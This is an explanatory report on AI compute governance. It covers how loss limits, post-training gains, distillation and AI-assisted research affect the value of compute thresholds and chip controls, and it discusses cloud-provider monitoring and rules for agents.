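In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow improvement, using 19 open reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. This suggests that a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of improvement, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent of the pace without a limit. The effect could be weaker at the leading companies, which would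 have a strong incentive to move effort into reinforcement learning. They might also find ways to give a model a worse loss than its abilities would suggest. As an extreme example, Ivanov describes a model that never writes the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could be very capable.

### Gains after training

A model can also improve without any change to its parameters. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three sources of such gains. They argue that tests before release will miss more and more of what people can do with a model.

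The first source is inference, where a model can match a larger one by writing more tokens or combining many attempts. One such technique let a model with 4 billion parameters perform as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

The software around a model can also improve a system by giving the model tools or dividing work among several agents. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Developing this software takes expertise and some inference, but anyone can copy the method once it is public.

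The third source is special assets, such as classified data or laboratory equipment, that the developer did not have when testing the model. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. Few organisations hold such assets, and outsiders can hardly estimate what a model could do with them.

None of this counts towards the legal thresholds for training compute. Suppose an agent uses 100 million tokens to search a program for security flaws, at 100 billion FLOP per token. The search takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold.

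Goemans and colleagues therefore look to the cloud companies that run the models, which could verify customers, scan a small part of their activity for signs of misuse, or watch for unusual patterns of computation. But critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules, and a customer who rents bare hardware may keep its work confidential. Patterns of computation may not stand out either, because the search for flaws would occupy one H100 for about seven hours at 40 per cent utilisation, an unremarkable workload for any provider. The team thinks the methods work best together. For example, a spike in computation and a warning from an automated content filter might justify inspecting a customer's records, unless the customer is a verified user with a legitimate reason for the work.

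For agents, they propose limits on what each one can access, unique identifiers that link actions to an agent, and rules for how agents communicate. An identifier, for example, would have helped AWS distinguish the DN42 agent from its operator. They also want agents tested in groups, because evaluating one model can't show how several will coordinate.

Goemans and colleagues accept that many of these ideas face legal and technical obstacles. They also discuss the objection that the underlying model still determines how much the extra software or computation can achieve. Big Sleep, for example, used a model at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the largest developers still own the best systems. They would therefore keep the rules on models and add these measures to them.

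### Learning from a stronger model

A developer short of compute can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger model from a competitor with plenty of compute, a technique called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

The training itself can be very cheap. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the usual formula gives

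6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do that in about 33 hours at 40 per cent utilisation. That much computation is less than a tenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would begin to require approval. Pretraining the student model would take far more, but a developer can start from an open model that someone else has already pretrained.

How much the student learns depends on its size and the test. Epoch AI gives these results for R1 and for students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

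| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores nearly as well as its teacher in mathematics but almost a third lower in science. Someone who looked only at the mathematics scores would greatly overestimate how much of the teacher's ability distillation preserves.

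This is one reason for the disagreement about Chinese models. MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what the R1 experiment needed, and Epoch AI thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model. It guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, but it calls the evidence patchy. Distillation alone probably can't produce good reasoning across many kinds of task, because that usually requires a developer to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much of their compute budgets on experiments, which they probably wouldn't do if copying could replace research.

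Distillation shifts some control from chip owners to the people who decide who may use a model. A frontier developer can keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers, but that would reduce its revenue, and it can't take back outputs that competitors have already collected.

### Better methods also need chips

Companies with the most compute can use better methods too. If a discovery triples everyone's efficiency, a developer with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times the effective compute. Its advantage may even grow, because some methods work better in larger runs and take large experiments to test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

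The history of language models also supports this view. According to MIT CSAIL's summary of the 2024 study, compute contributed more to past improvements than better algorithms did, and the algorithms' share shrank over time. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the study, thinks algorithms kept improving at a steady rate while compute grew faster.

Imitators also lose time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. That was quick, but Google DeepMind could use those months to make further progress. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

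So chips still do a lot to decide who gets somewhere first, but they are much less good at keeping others away. With a tenth of the leader's compute, a developer needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to build what the leader can build today:

years needed = log 10 ÷ log (gain per year)

At threefold a year, that takes about two years, and at MIRI's rates for catching up, seven to ten months. A two-year lead is very valuable to a company competing for customers, but a government that wants nobody to build a particular dangerous model gains only a delay, unless it uses the time to prepare.

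A government could try to restrict the methods themselves, as the draft treaty would, but this might not work without limits on compute. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, developers who keep building larger clusters would get more out of methods that are already public.

### Can research labour replace compute?

AI systems now do much of the work of finding better methods. This could let a developer speed up its research without more chips if that work can substitute for experiments. Otherwise, faster researchers will mostly wait for experimental results.

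A simple formula shows the limit. Let *s* be the share of a project's time spent waiting for experiments, and let AI do the rest *n* times as fast:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If experiments take 40 per cent of the time and everything else goes six times as fast, the project finishes in half the time. Even with infinitely fast researchers, it can't go more than 2.5 times as fast. Better researchers can also reduce *s*, the share of time spent on experiments, by choosing more informative ones, as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal.

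Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without running into a shortage of compute. That would rule out the strictest view, that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more chips. Compute could still limit progress after research speeds up a little more, as in the example, and Davidson still considers this plausible.

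The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR also writes that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's compute was also growing fast, so its experience doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips. A company could test that by giving some teams more AI labour while holding their compute constant.

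The answer matters most if AI systems come to do all of the research. Davidson describes a common model in which the outcome depends on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Very roughly, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency lets the same chips run 10 per cent more AI researchers. If *r* is 1.2, their extra work produces a further 12 per cent gain, then 14.4, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, the gains shrink to 8 per cent and then 6.4. *r* would be lower if compute for experiments were scarce, or if new methods helped only in larger runs.

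If *r* is above 1, a developer could improve its systems very quickly on the chips it already has, and refusing to sell it more would do little to stop it. A rival with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, so how many chips each developer has at the start could matter more than any later purchase.
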